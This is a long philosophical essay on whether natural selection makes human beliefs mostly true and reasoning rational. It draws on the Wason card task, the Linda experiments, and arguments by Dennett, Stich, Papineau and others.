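# Does natural selection guarantee mostly true beliefs and rational inference?

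## What is being claimed about evolution and the mind

Human brains evolved by natural selection. Several philosophers, including Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor, have taken this as a reason to think that most human beliefs are true and most human reasoning is sound. They argue that animals that badly misjudged their surroundings would have left few descendants, so the minds alive today should judge well. Opponents reply that survival and reproduction do not require truth or good logic, and that a way of thinking that is biased or takes little effort may serve an animal just as well. The dispute is philosophical, but it draws on evolutionary biology and on experiments in the psychology of reasoning. It also matters to engineers who build AI systems to infer what people want from their choices, because these engineers usually assume that people choose more or less rationally.

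### Two errors of reasoning

The controversy intensified once psychologists began to document reasoning errors in the laboratory. The standard example is the selection task, a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason reported in 1966. *Natural and contrived experience in a reasoning problem* (Wason and Shapiro, 1971) describes a typical version. A person sees four cards, showing D, K, 3 and 7, and knows that each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The experimenter states the rule that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. The person is then asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule holds for these four.

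The right answer is the D and the 7. A number other than 3 behind the D would break the rule, and so would a D behind the 7. Turning over the 3 or the K doesn't help, because the rule allows any letter with a 3 and any number with a K. Of 128 students in four early experiments, 5 chose the D and the 7, 59 chose the D and the 3, and 42 chose the D alone. Like everyone else, these students descend from people who judged their surroundings well enough to survive and reproduce, so it is odd that most of them failed to test a one-line rule correctly.

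People also persist in this mistake. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, reports that when experimenters turned over a card a student had passed over and the hidden side broke the rule, many students agreed that the card made the rule false but still insisted that nobody had needed to look at it. The puzzle has not become easier with time. Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues (2021), in *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, gave a version with letters and numbers to 2,643 school students in Luxembourg, and 14 per cent solved it.

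Yet people do much better when the rule concerns something familiar. Wason and Shapiro gave half of a group of 32 students a rule about an experimenter's journeys, such as "Every time I go to Manchester I travel by car". Ten of these 16 found the right cards, against two of the 16 who had letters and numbers. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, pooled 228 experiments and counted the four most common answers. The correct one made up 19 per cent of these for abstract rules, 29 per cent for everyday rules and 64 per cent when people had to catch rule-breakers, such as under-age beer drinkers. Looking for people who may be breaking a rule is a different task from finding out whether a rule is true, so the last figure may not be directly comparable with the others. Even so, these differences are hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply apply the laws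 of logic, which are the same whatever the subject.

A second error concerns probability. In Stich's telling, people read a sketch of someone's personality and judge how likely it is that the person belongs to various groups. If the sketch makes him sound very like a Republican and not much like a lawyer, they rate "lawyer" as unlikely and "Republican lawyer" as moderately likely. This cannot be right, because every Republican lawyer is a lawyer. In symbols, with A for Republican and B for lawyer,

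P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A given B),

and since the last term can never exceed one, the probability of the pair can never exceed that of B alone. Psychologists call this the conjunction rule, and a judgement that breaks it the conjunction fallacy or conjunction error.

The example seems to be based on a study that the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman ran in Jerusalem in 1974, with Israeli parties in place of American ones, and described in *Judgments Of and By Representativeness* (1981). They gave 184 people four sketches, each of which fitted an occupation and clashed with a political party, or the reverse. Half the participants ranked the probability of items on lists that included the occupation and the party separately, and the other half ranked lists that included the two combined, such as a cab driver who belongs to the Labor party. The second group ranked the combination as more probable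 than the first group ranked the part that clashed with the sketch. When other participants ranked the same items by how well each matched the sketch, the order was almost identical. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people were judging probability by resemblance, which they called the representativeness heuristic (a heuristic is a simple rule that ignores part of the available information).

In Jerusalem, different people had judged the combination and the single description, so nobody had contradicted himself. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) had the same people judge both. They described Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice, and asked 142 students which was more probable, that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent picked the feminist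 bank teller. When 60 students had to say which statement they would bet on for a ten-dollar prize, 56 per cent still picked the feminist bank teller, although that bet could not win more often than the other. Practising physicians made the same kind of error about combinations of symptoms.

Tversky and Kahneman found evidence that the students had not taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist", a reading that would make their answer reasonable. When another group rated each statement on a scale, a format that gives no reason to read the plain statement so narrowly, 82 per cent still rated the feminist bank teller higher. They also interviewed 36 graduate students who had taken part in an earlier run. After hearing the argument for the conjunction rule, more than two thirds admitted that they had chosen the combination and had been wrong. Tversky and Kahneman concede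 that the interviewers may have nudged them, but the students' later acceptance of the rule is still some evidence that they had broken it by mistake.

### What "irrational" is meant to cover

These experiments measure people against logic, probability theory and decision theory (the theory of how to choose well given one's beliefs and aims). Reasoning that follows these norms counts as rational inference, and the charge of irrationality is that people regularly depart from them. Nobody disputes that people reason badly when drunk, exhausted or furious. To set such lapses aside, Stich borrows a distinction from linguistics in *Is Man a Rational Animal?* A speaker who loses track of a very long sentence has made a slip of performance, but the speaker's competence, the grammar in their head, is intact. If reasoning works the same way, a defender of human rationality can concede any number of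 slips but must deny that the rules people reason by are defective.

The errors in the card and Linda experiments seem to be more than slips, since the participants were sober, most were students, and they erred in the same direction. But the results do not show that the underlying rules are bad. Wason and Shapiro themselves suggested that students may have treated the four cards as a sample from a larger pack and looked for instances that would make the rule more probable. Someone who understood the task that way would have had some reason to turn over the 3. Whether an answer is irrational depends partly on which question the person was trying to answer, and experimenters cannot always tell.

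### True, reliable, rational, useful

Much confusion in this debate comes from failing to distinguish four properties: the truth of beliefs, the reliability of methods for forming them, the rationality of inferences, and the usefulness of actions. Ordinary cases show how easily one can occur without the others.

Suppose a woman believes a horoscope's prediction that good news will reach her on Tuesday, and it does. Her belief was true, but she formed it by an unreliable method. A reliable method yields mostly true beliefs in the environment where someone uses it, and horoscopes are wrong about as often as guesses.

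A method can also be reliable without being rational. Whenever a man sees a wet street, he reasons that if it has rained the street is wet, the street is wet, and therefore it has rained. In a town where only rain wets the streets, he will nearly always be right. But his argument is deductively invalid, and it will start to mislead him if the council begins washing the streets. A charitable critic could interpret his thought as a sensible judgement of probability, which would not be irrational. Much of the dispute over the experiments is about when people's reasoning should be interpreted this charitably.

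Rational inference does not ensure truth. A traveller consults the official timetable, concludes that her train leaves at 9.40, and arrives to find it gone because the printer made a mistake. She reasoned well from bad evidence. Stich gives a more extreme case, adapted from Descartes, in which a demon begins to feed two people systematically deceptive experiences. One of them reasons as most people do and so comes to believe one falsehood after another. The other, an inmate of an asylum, draws mad conclusions that happen to fit the deception and turn out true. If being rational just meant using a method that yields true beliefs in one's actual circumstances, the inmate would be the rational one. Many philosophers find that absurd. Others have tried to repair the definition, with disputed success.

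A false belief can be useful. If a man sets his watch ten minutes fast and then forgets that he did, he believes every morning that it is later than it is, and this helps him catch his bus.

### What natural selection acts on

Natural selection occurs when organisms in a population differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and some of the inherited differences affect how many descendants an organism leaves. The variants that lead to more descendants then become more common over the generations. Biologists call an organism's expected success in leaving descendants its fitness. They use expected rather than actual success because chance events, such as a lightning strike, can kill even the best-equipped animal in a herd.

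An adaptation is a trait that exists because it raised fitness in past environments. The heart's pumping is an adaptation, while its thumping sound is a by-product that did nothing to help the pumping spread. It is seldom obvious whether a habit of thought is an adaptation or a by-product. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, whose view Stich sets out, hold that the mind is a collection of specialised devices that selection shaped for problems of hunter-gatherer life, such as recognising faces or detecting cheats. On this view, it is not very surprising that people can spot an under-age drinker but are baffled by the card showing a 7 when a similar problem uses letters and numbers.

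Fitness is also narrower than usefulness in the everyday sense. Contraception serves its users' purposes but lowers the number of their descendants. So when someone in this debate calls something useful, it matters whether the belief or inference serves the person's own aims or helps them reproduce.

Apart from the energy the brain spends forming and storing it, a belief affects fitness only through what the believer does. Suppose two foragers both refuse to wade across a bend in a river. One believes that crocodiles live there, and the other believes that a spirit drowns trespassers. As long as both stay out of the water, the crocodiles eat neither of them, and selection does not favor the true belief over the false one. Defenders of the argument from evolution will answer that the two beliefs would eventually lead to different behavior, for example if the crocodiles moved downstream and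 only one forager thought to look for them there. The dispute depends a good deal on how often such differences arose and how much they affected fitness.

### Guarantee, likelihood, presumption

Stich summarises the argument from natural selection as follows. Selection favours ways of reasoning that generally yield true beliefs, because true beliefs generally help an organism cope. Such ways of reasoning are rational, so selection favours rational ways of reasoning. The argument moves from useful to true and reliable, and then from reliable to rational. Each step crosses one of the gaps described above, so each needs its own defence.

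The argument's claims also become stronger along the way. The first is that after long selection "we can expect" mostly true beliefs, with some exceptions. The later claim about human beings is that they "must" reason rationally and that psychologists who report widespread irrationality have misread their results. An expectation with exceptions cannot support a "must", so it matters which of three theses a given author is defending.

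Someone may hold that selection guarantees rationality. A single well-established case of systematic irrationality would refute this view, so its defenders have to explain away every finding that appears to show one, including the results of the card and Linda experiments.

A more modest claim is that selection makes rationality likely. A few experiments in which people reason badly count against this claim but do not refute it. How strongly they count against it depends on what share of everyday inferences resemble the ones people get wrong in the laboratory. The experiments do not measure that share, and psychologists choose puzzles like Wason's because people fail them.

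Or selection may support only a presumption of rationality, a rule about where inquiry should start and who must provide evidence. A court presumes that the accused is innocent without holding that most defendants are. Similarly, one might treat people as rational in any given matter until someone shows otherwise, and then give up the assumption in that matter alone. The evidence already looks strong enough to overturn the presumption for questions like the one about Linda, but nobody has offered a reason to overturn it for judging whether a branch will bear one's weight. Even this weak thesis needs some support from the facts about selection, because otherwise one could adopt the presumption without appealing to evolution.

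## The case that selection makes beliefs mostly true and reasoning rational

In a well-known remark supporting this view, the American philosopher W. V. Quine wrote in *Natural Kinds* (1969) that creatures that keep getting their inductions wrong have "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind". An induction is an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Someone who falls ill after eating a red berry on a wet morning could conclude that those berries are harmful, that all red things are harmful, or that eating in the rain is dangerous. Which conclusion comes naturally depends on which things strike the person as similar. Quine thought that people are born with a rough sense of similarity, and that natural selection presumably produced this sense so far as it fits the regularities of nature and gives us reasonable success in simple inductions.

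This modest claim concerns simple expectations, and it does not imply that people will judge well whether Linda is a bank teller. Quine added that science gradually moves away from our animal sense of similarity towards better standards. Daniel Dennett, another American philosopher, drew stronger conclusions from selection and connected it with a general theory of what it is to have beliefs.

### Predicting behaviour by assuming rationality

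Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, begins with the problem of predicting a chess-playing computer's next move. In principle, someone could work it out from the physics of the circuits, but the calculation would be hopelessly long. Someone who knew the program could follow its instructions instead. A human opponent can usually do neither, so their best hope is to work out which move would be most rational, given the rules, the position and the aim of winning, and expect that one. Dennett calls these methods the physical stance, the design stance and the intentional stance. "Intentional" here is a technical word for states that are about something, such as beliefs and desires.

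Ten years later Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, spelled out the procedure. One decides to treat the thing as a rational agent. One then works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and which desires it ought to have on the same grounds. Finally one predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. In another essay, *Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology*, he condensed this into three rules. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a critique that first appeared in 1981, quotes them. In substance they are:

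1. A system's beliefs are those it ought to have, given what it can perceive, what it needs to know and what has happened to it. In general they are true and relevant to its life.
2. Its desires are the ones that a creature with its biological needs should have, allowing for how it can best meet those needs in practice. Evolved creatures therefore want to survive and procreate, and so want food, security, health, sex and whatever else seems to them to further these ends.
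3. Its behaviour consists of the acts that would be rational for an agent with those beliefs and desires.

Suppose a mouse sees a cat at the hole on its left and cheese at the hole on its right. By the first rule, it believes that the cat is on the left and the cheese on the right. By the second, it wants to eat and to avoid the cat. By the third, it will go right. Most people would predict this without knowing anything about the brains of mice. Dennett points out that in making this prediction, we also credit the mouse with some logic. It has to combine "there is a cat to the left" with "if there is a cat to the left, I had better not go left" and conclude that it had better not go left, a step that logicians call modus ponens. A mouse that held both beliefs but couldn't combine them might do anything, so knowing its beliefs wouldn't help us predict its behavior.

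For Dennett, anything whose behaviour people can reliably and extensively predict by assuming it is rational is a believer in the full sense. He admits that this does not explain how a mouse or a person manages to be rational. He compares talk of beliefs in psychology to a loan, which the theorist must repay by describing mechanisms that produce rational behaviour without any intelligence of their own. Until then, one can still ask why the assumption of rationality succeeds so often, and his answer is natural selection.

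### What evolution adds

Selection also helps with a problem in the method. An observer who sees a man standing under a tree can infer that he believes it is raining only by assuming that he wants to stay dry, and can infer that he wants to stay dry only by assuming that he believes the tree will shelter him. Many combinations of belief and desire would fit the same behaviour, so the observer needs independent evidence of what the man is likely to want or believe. What an evolved creature needs to survive provides that evidence.

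Dennett illustrates this with a journey to a distant planet, where we find things that move about, multiply, decay and seem to react to events, but may otherwise be completely unlike us. If we have reason to think that natural selection has been at work there, he argues, we can be sure that these creatures respond to at least some of the more common events around them in ways that normally help them propagate. We can then find out what threatens and sustains a creature with that physical makeup, and work out which goals would suit it and what information would help it reach them. We ascribe these to the creature as its desires and beliefs, correct them as we learn more, and start predicting its behavior. Dennett says the assumption that the creatures are well designed is "grounded in faith in natural selection". If evolution has designed them well, as he thinks it must in the long run, our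 predictions will be "reliable enough to be useful".

Dennett supposes that these aliens, being rational, will share our belief in logical truths, even though they may have none of our pleasures or fears and may perceive by radar. This seems to go further than his premise allows. A creature that responds suitably to common events must have some way of getting from what it senses to a suitable act, but that could fall far short of logic.

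Dennett writes of evolution guaranteeing specific things about people, rather than rationality in general. In *Intentional Systems* he speaks of a guarantee three times, always in his own voice. On page 97 he bets that more than nine hundred of a thousand American mathematicians would answer that seven times five is thirty-five, and he attributes this to the "evolution-guaranteed" fact that people in general are well enough designed to get the answer right and to want to. On page 100 he attributes the success of game theory in predicting human choices to an "evolutionary guarantee" that humans are well designed as players of games. On page 104 he holds that evolution guarantees only that people's statements of their own beliefs are generally accurate. On page 76 of *True Believers*, reprinted in *Mind Design II*, he writes that our long evolution guarantees that applying the intentional strategy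 to human beings is "a safe bet".

Dennett asserts all four claims, but none of them implies that every human inference will be sound, and a safe bet can still turn out wrong. The mathematicians are also a strange example, because knowing that seven fives are thirty-five didn't help anyone's ancestors leave more descendants. Schooling explains the answer more directly than selection does, though evolution contributed brains that can learn arithmetic. Dennett calls the evolutionary answer true and brief but "strikingly uninformative", because it doesn't explain how the machinery in our heads works.

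### False beliefs among true ones

Dennett's case for mostly true beliefs rests on more than selection. In *True Believers* he observes that we credit people with knowing about whatever matters to them, if they have been in a position to learn about it. If someone was present, awake and able to see while a gun was being loaded, we do not accept "I didn't know it was loaded" without an extraordinary story. False beliefs always need such a story, and the story consists mainly of true beliefs. In Dennett's image, false beliefs "grow in a culture medium of true beliefs". If a man in a bar wrongly believes that there is a snake on a barstool, we can make sense of his error only by supposing that he rightly believes that he seems to see a snake, that he is sitting in a bar, and that the stool he is looking at is less than a yard away. If he believes a lie that Jones told him, he is still right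 that Jones told him so, and probably right that Jones is clever.

Dennett guesses that, if anyone could count beliefs, which he very much doubts, fewer than ten per cent of a person's beliefs would be exceptions to the rule that people believe the relevant truths available to them. Without a way of counting, the claim that most beliefs are true means little. A critic may count a man's religious and political convictions and find most of them false, whereas Dennett includes everyday beliefs. Even if everything the ancient Greek philosopher Democritus taught about physics was wrong, he must also have had vast numbers of everyday beliefs, such as which house he lived in and what to look for in a pair of sandals. Nearly all of those were true, and Dennett sees no reason to think that a false theory of matter corrupted them.

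This argument relies on a claim about the concept of belief. In the 1971 essay, Dennett writes that the power to form beliefs could not help a species survive unless it yielded true ones, but he immediately calls this way of putting it "eccentric" and possibly misleading. It suggests that some species might have evolved a faculty of mostly false beliefs and then lost it because it was useless. He thinks such a faculty is impossible, because states that matched the world so badly wouldn't count as beliefs. If so, believers are mostly right by definition, and selection only has to explain why there are any believers. But a definition cannot show that a particular brain works well. Someone who distrusts human judgement could accept the definition and still ask how many of the things people say and think are beliefs in this sense.

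Dennett's own answer may leave out much of what the psychologists study. He distinguishes beliefs from what he calls opinions, which are roughly bets on the truth of a particular sentence. He writes that once the two are separated, the claim that most beliefs are true becomes nearly trivial. A student who picks "feminist bank teller" from a list of printed statements is betting on a sentence, so the choice looks like an opinion. The Linda experiment is therefore not a serious challenge to the claim that most beliefs are true, but that claim gives no reason to think people are good at the kind of reasoning the experiment tests.

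### The argument in numbered steps

One can state the argument from natural selection without adopting Dennett's account of belief:

1. Our ancestors differed in how they formed beliefs, and their offspring inherited some of these differences.
2. Beliefs affected fitness by guiding action, and in the environments of the time true beliefs generally guided action better than false ones.
3. Selection therefore favoured reliable ways of forming beliefs.
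4. Reliable ways of forming beliefs are, on the whole, rational ones.
5. Selection therefore favoured rational inference, and human beings, as products of long selection, have mostly true beliefs and mostly reason rationally.

The conclusion depends on inferring that beliefs are true because they are useful, and that reasoning is rational because it is reliable. It also assumes that selection had enough time and variation to produce what it favoured.

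In *Three Cheers for Propositional Attitudes* (1981), the philosopher Jerry Fodor claimed that natural selection secures the elements of logic in any organism that survives. Even if he was right, an animal could have these rudiments and still reason badly about probabilities or fail Wason's four-card selection task. Fodor later came to think that evolution settles nothing about whether beliefs are mostly true or reasoning is rational.

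True beliefs should guide action better than false ones because people use the same belief for many purposes. A forager who fears crocodiles and one who fears a spirit do equally well as long as all that matters is keeping out of the water. But the one who fears the spirit might make an offering to it and then wade in, or let her children play on the bank because she thinks the spirit objects only to people entering the water. The one who fears crocodiles can avoid both mistakes without learning anything more. Suppose, crudely, that a false belief has a four in five chance of serving any one purpose as well as the truth would, and that these chances are independent. The chance that it does as well as the truth for all of ten purposes is then 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent.

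Errors also spread, because people use some beliefs as premises for others. To illustrate this, Dennett imagines giving a thermostat eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel. With each addition, its belief-like states can serve as premises in more reasoning. This seems to me the best support for the second premise, but it is strong for beliefs about water, prey and neighbours, which bear on many actions, and weak for beliefs about how the world began, which bear on few. A mistake can also be harmless for nearly every purpose, as when someone avoids a safe mushroom where there is plenty of other food.

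Accuracy may also have come about less directly. In *The Evolution of Knowledge*, Papineau argues that the human talent for forming accurate beliefs began as a by-product of two other abilities, means-end thinking (working out which steps would bring about a goal) and understanding of mind (which includes grasping that people have beliefs). He holds that our ancestors needed only these two abilities to reach a high level of accuracy. For example, someone who understands that beliefs can be wrong might make it a goal to get them right, and then look for ways to do so, such as going back to check or asking a better witness. Since accurate beliefs are useful, Papineau expects that selection then encouraged the search for them directly.

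Papineau argues that evolution gave people the capacity to correct their own thinking, but not sound reasoning by default. One of his examples is a cancer test. One per cent of people like you have the disease, and the test detects every case but also gives a positive result for ten per cent of the healthy. Of 1,000 such people, the 10 with the disease test positive, and so do 99 of the 990 who are healthy. If you test positive, your chance of having cancer is therefore 10 in 109, or about nine per cent. Only a small minority of people solve puzzles of this kind, and Papineau takes this as evidence that ordinary people's basic intellectual inclinations are irrational. He uses the capacity for self-correction to explain how such a species still managed to send a man to the moon.

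His proposal that a method of reasoning is rational to the extent that it yields true beliefs bears on the fourth premise. It makes the step from reliable to rational true by definition, but it departs from the standard the experimenters used, which was logic and probability theory. He also grants that people sensibly want more than reliability from their methods. They want information on things that matter to them, without spending too much time or effort. Someone who spent a month counting the blades of grass in his garden would gain a true belief but waste the month. Selection would presumably favor methods that combine these qualities well, and the most reliable method may not be one of them.

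### Why selection might favour good logic

In *Could Evolution Explain Our Reliability about Logic?*, the philosopher Joshua Schechter starts from the fact that, after reflection and discussion, people mostly accept logical truths and reject logical falsehoods. Logical truths don't depend on what people think, and nobody can see or hear them. It would be an "amazing cosmic accident" if our beliefs matched them for no reason. He suggests that they match because we reason with reliable rules of deduction, and that our ancestors inherited and passed on the use of these rules because it helped them survive and reproduce. For example, if an animal believes that a predator is in one of two groves, and then learns that the predator isn't in the first, the animal had better conclude that it is in the second.

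Schechter lists four difficulties for such an explanation. Selection seems able to explain why our mental mechanisms are useful, but perhaps not why they are highly reliable. It might explain sound reasoning about food and danger, but we also reason soundly about remote and complicated subjects. It might explain why our rules have not led from truth to falsehood in practice, but not why they could not possibly do so, as validity requires. Finally, deduction yields no new information about the world, so its advantage is hard to see. The example of the groves suggests an answer to this last difficulty. An animal can hold both pieces of information without having combined them, and it needs the conclusion to know which way to run.

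He thinks the other three have answers too, but he claims only that nothing in principle rules out an evolutionary explanation, not that one must be correct. His explanation also takes our reliability about logic as given and looks for its cause. It can show that this reliability would be no miracle, but it couldn't persuade someone who doubted that we have it.

These two defenders disagree about the selection task. Schechter regards errors like those in Wason's experiments as largely slips of performance, and takes the underlying rules to be reliable. Papineau thinks a defect in the underlying competence best explains such errors. Both accept that evolution shaped the mind, so the appeal to selection doesn't settle the disagreement. The students who saw a card refute the rule and still insisted that nobody had needed to turn it over are easier to explain on Papineau's view, since people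 usually recognise a slip once someone points it out.

### Cleverness and good design

The philosopher Ruth Millikan also bases her account of the mind on natural selection. *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* describes rational behaviour as a disposition to respond to a wide variety of situations in a wide variety of ways that suit the context and further the animal's interests. Such an intricate and finely tuned disposition would be absurdly improbable as an accident, so if a creature has it, we can infer that selection produced it because it furthers the animal's interests.

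Millikan, however, argues from observed rationality to selection, while the numbered argument goes from selection to rationality. That second inference is less safe, as her own example shows. Tortoises are not at all clever, yet they have outlasted nearly every other largish kind of animal by growing shells and pulling in their heads. Alligators and crocodiles get by with tiny brains and a few tricks. Selection favours flexible reasoning only in some ways of life, and an animal with a strong enough shell or jaws may never need it. So we cannot conclude that a species reasons well just because it evolved. For humans, we also need the evidence of what people do.

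The example also counts against Dennett's later description of his method. In 1987 he called the intentional stance a limiting case of the design stance, in which one assumes only that the design, whatever it is, is optimal. Millikan replies that being designed to do something optimally is not the same as being designed to be rational. So if we knew that selection had operated on the distant planet, we could expect its creatures to cope, but they might cope as tortoises do rather than by being rational.

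### How much error Dennett allows

Dennett's method starts from the ideal of perfect rationality and revises it downwards as the evidence requires. He never held that people meet the ideal. In the 1971 essay he considers a creature that follows modus ponens on some subjects and not on others, and suggests that we stop crediting it with the general rule and credit it with separate rules for the subjects it can handle. The people who did much better at the card task when the rule concerned journeys or under-age drinkers are somewhat like this creature. But as such exceptions pile up, prediction from the intentional stance becomes more cumbersome, and eventually the observer has to drop the assumption of rationality and study how the creature works.

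He refuses, though, to build a fixed allowance for error into the concept of belief. Suppose that in a large population of poor chess players, the average game contains three illegal moves that neither player notices. We would say that these people are playing chess and breaking its rules, not that they are playing a different game that allows three illegal moves. Similarly, in his view, people who contradict themselves are still subject to the norm of consistency. This keeps the standard high but leaves entirely open how often people make errors, which is what the experimenters want to know.

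Stich objected that selection favours useful beliefs, whether or not they are true. Dennett had already admitted in 1980, in a line Stich quotes, that he had left his claim about evolution and rationality "so open-ended that it is hard to argue against efficiently". In his fuller reply, *Making Sense of Ourselves*, he grants that false beliefs can sometimes serve an organism better than true ones. He thinks such circumstances are rare, and maintains that most of an evolved organism's beliefs will be true and most of its strategies rational. He also holds that a logically invalid strategy is not irrational if it nearly always works where the organism uses it. This makes his position easier to defend but brings him closer to his opponents, who had claimed only that people often depart from logic and probability theory.

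One of Dennett's footnotes describes an exception. An animal has to judge which rivals it could beat in a fight. It should believe that it would lose to the fiercest and beat the feeblest, but among the rest it does better to overrate some that it could in fact defeat. Fine discrimination takes time and energy, and even a stronger animal can lose through bad luck. In *The Evolution of Misbelief*, McKay and Dennett (2009) later looked for other false beliefs that selection might have favoured. An animal that overrates three rivals out of twenty is still right about the other seventeen, so the example is compatible with mostly true beliefs, though not with the idea that selection always favours the truth. It leaves open how common such cases are.

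## The case that selection rewards useful beliefs, true or false

Dennett accepted that an animal may benefit from overrating itself against a few rivals, but he thought such useful errors were rare. Stich, an American philosopher who sides with the experimental psychologists, thinks selection could build error into the methods animals and people use to form beliefs. He first made the case in 1981, expanded it in "Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?" (1985), and returned to it in his book *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990).

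Stich attacks the argument that selection favours reliable ways of forming beliefs, and therefore rational ones. Dennett had only hinted at this argument. Stich assembled the full version, and says only that Dennett had "at least flirted" with it. If the refutation works, it defeats anyone who thinks that evolution rules out widespread irrationality. It does less damage to Dennett, who often claimed only that treating people as rational is a safe bet.

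### Rats and new flavours

The 1981 paper makes two points against the claim that selection favours reliable methods. First, a false belief sometimes helps an animal more than a true one would. Second, even where true beliefs would be best, selection may favour a process that is wrong most of the time if it is probably right when it matters. Stich imagines an animal that lives among many suitable foods. It falls ill once after a meal and falsely concludes that everything even loosely similar is poisonous. It then avoids a lot of wholesome food, but it has plenty left and is unlikely to poison itself the same way twice.

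In 1985 Stich described a real animal that behaves rather like this. The psychologist John Garcia and his co-workers gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour, then a dose of radiation large enough to make them ill. After a single episode the rats strongly avoided that flavour. Other laboratories found the same effect when as much as 12 hours separated the meal from the radiation. The rats did not learn to avoid the cage in which they had eaten, or pellets of a distinctive size. If they had eaten two things before falling ill, they tended to avoid the unfamiliar flavour even when they had eaten something familiar after it. In Stich's words, the rat behaves "as though it believes" that anything with that taste will make it deathly ill. He thinks this tendency is innate and a product of selection.

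In the laboratory, the rats' belief that the food made them ill is false, because the radiation caused the illness. Wild rats do not meet radiation sources, so this case alone shows little about beliefs formed in nature. But Stich suspects that wild rats, like people, get most of their acute illnesses from viruses and bacteria that do not travel in food, let alone in distinctively flavoured food. If he is right, most of the aversions that rats form in nature are based on false beliefs about what made them ill.

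Invented figures show how such a rule could still win. Suppose the rats in a colony fall ill 100 times, each time some hours after trying a new food. The food caused 20 of these illnesses and viruses caused the other 80. Giving up a harmless food lowers a rat's fitness by one unit, because there is plenty else to eat, while eating a poisonous food again lowers it by 50. Rats that always blame the food will be wrong 80 times and lose 80 units in total. Rats that never blame the food will be wrong only 20 times, but they will eat the 20 poisonous foods again and lose 1,000 units.

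A more careful rat could be more accurate than both. If it nibbled each suspect food again in tiny amounts, it might judge 95 of the 100 correctly and wrongly give up five harmless foods, losing only 5 units. But if the nibbling used up two units per food, in time and mild sickness, the total loss would be 205 units, and the careful rat would still do worse than the one that always blames the food. Stich stressed this kind of burden in 1990, arguing that selection might well favor a less reliable method that uses fewer resources.

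These results depend on food being plentiful. If giving up a food meant losing 15 units, always blaming the food would lose 1,200 units, never blaming it would still lose 1,000, and careful nibbling would lose 275. The most accurate method would then have a clear advantage, so the example does not show that selection tends to favour error. Whether selection favours accuracy depends on losses that neither Stich nor Dennett had measured. The philosopher Christopher Stephens later complained that both sides had answered yes or no to a question that calls for detailed models of when true beliefs are advantageous.

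Stich admits that he knows of no studies of what makes wild rats ill, but he argues that his point would survive even if his guess were wrong. If biologists discovered that bad food causes nine tenths of these illnesses, the rats' rule would be reliable, but only because of a fact about rat diseases. If the diseases had been different, nobody who understood natural selection would have been puzzled to find rats following the same rule and mostly going wrong. Yet they should be puzzled if selection weeds out unreliable methods, as the argument from natural selection claims. This is a good answer to anyone who claims a guarantee, but a weaker one to someone who claims only that selection makes reliable methods likely. Testing that weaker claim requires knowing how often selection has in fact settled on methods that are mostly wrong, which a possible case can't show.

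"Reliable" can mean two things. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith distinguishes Cartesian reliability, roughly the chance that a belief is true given that the animal holds it, from Jamesian reliability, the chance that the animal holds the belief given that it is true. The rats that always blame the food condemn 100 foods, of which 20 are poisonous, so their Cartesian reliability is only 20 per cent. But they condemn every poisonous food, so their Jamesian reliability is 100 per cent. The argument from natural selection is about Cartesian reliability, but an animal that might eat poison needs Jamesian reliability more.

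An animal can often gain more true beliefs only by risking more false ones. If it believed something only when it could not be wrong, it would have no false beliefs, but it would also overlook most of the dangers and opportunities around it. The philosophers Roche and Sober use natural selection to show that organisms that take risks in forming beliefs can be fitter than organisms that take none. This is a general reason to expect creatures with beliefs to have some false ones, but not to expect most of their beliefs to be false.

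### Whether the rats believe anything

Critics might object that the rats acquire an aversion, which is not a belief and so cannot be false. The objection has some force, because people can have a protective aversion without the false belief. A man who eats oysters and comes down with a stomach virus the same night may be unable to eat oysters for years, even though he knows the virus made him sick.

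Stich replies that this misses the point. Selection has produced aversions to foods that are mostly harmless, and it could just as well produce ways of inferring that are usually wrong but are right when it matters most. His reply shows that such ways of inferring are possible, but not that they were needed. Disgust already keeps the oyster eater away from oysters, and his accurate belief about them still lets him serve them to his guests. The evidence from rats cannot settle whether this sort of caution usually affects beliefs or only choices, because rats cannot report what they think made them ill.

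The philosopher Bence Nanay treats Stich's objection, usually called the "better safe than sorry" argument, as the standard case against the idea that selection favours correct representation. He concludes that correctness is an advantage for some representations but not others, and that those it benefits include the ones directly involved in bringing about and guiding an action. A rat that is about to bite a pellet has to be right about where the pellet is. It cannot err on the safe side, because a bite too far to either side misses. Its belief about what made it ill last week does not guide its bite in this way. If Nanay is right, selection supports accuracy most strongly in perception and movement, and less strongly in the kind of reasoning that psychologists test with cards and personality sketches.

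### Rules stretched too far

Stich also denies that a method which generally yields true beliefs must be rational. He borrows an example from the zoologist John Alcock. A certain species of toad can learn in a single trial to refuse a noxious kind of millipede, but if someone rolls BBs (small round airgun shot) past it, it will keep swallowing them until it becomes what Stich calls "a living beanbag". Loosely speaking, the toad infers each time that the thing rolling past is good to eat. This way of inferring presumably serves it well in the wild, where small moving things are often insects, but Stich is inclined to say that it is still the wrong way to reason about shot.

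Stich sympathises with readers who don't know what would count as rational for a toad, so he adds a human example. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross argued in 1980 that people expect causes to resemble their effects and think, for example, that great events must have great causes and complex events must have complex ones. Nisbett and Ross used this to explain some remedies that an anthropologist had recorded among the Azande, a people of Central Africa. The Azande treated ringworm with fowl droppings, which look like the infection, and epilepsy with the burnt skull of a red bush monkey, whose jerky movements look like a seizure. Nisbett and Ross found the same habit in psychoanalysis and in everyday opinions about the causes of disease, crime and success. Stich grants that expecting causes to resemble effects may have served our hunter-gatherer ancestors well, but he thinks its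 use in these other fields is plainly a mistake.

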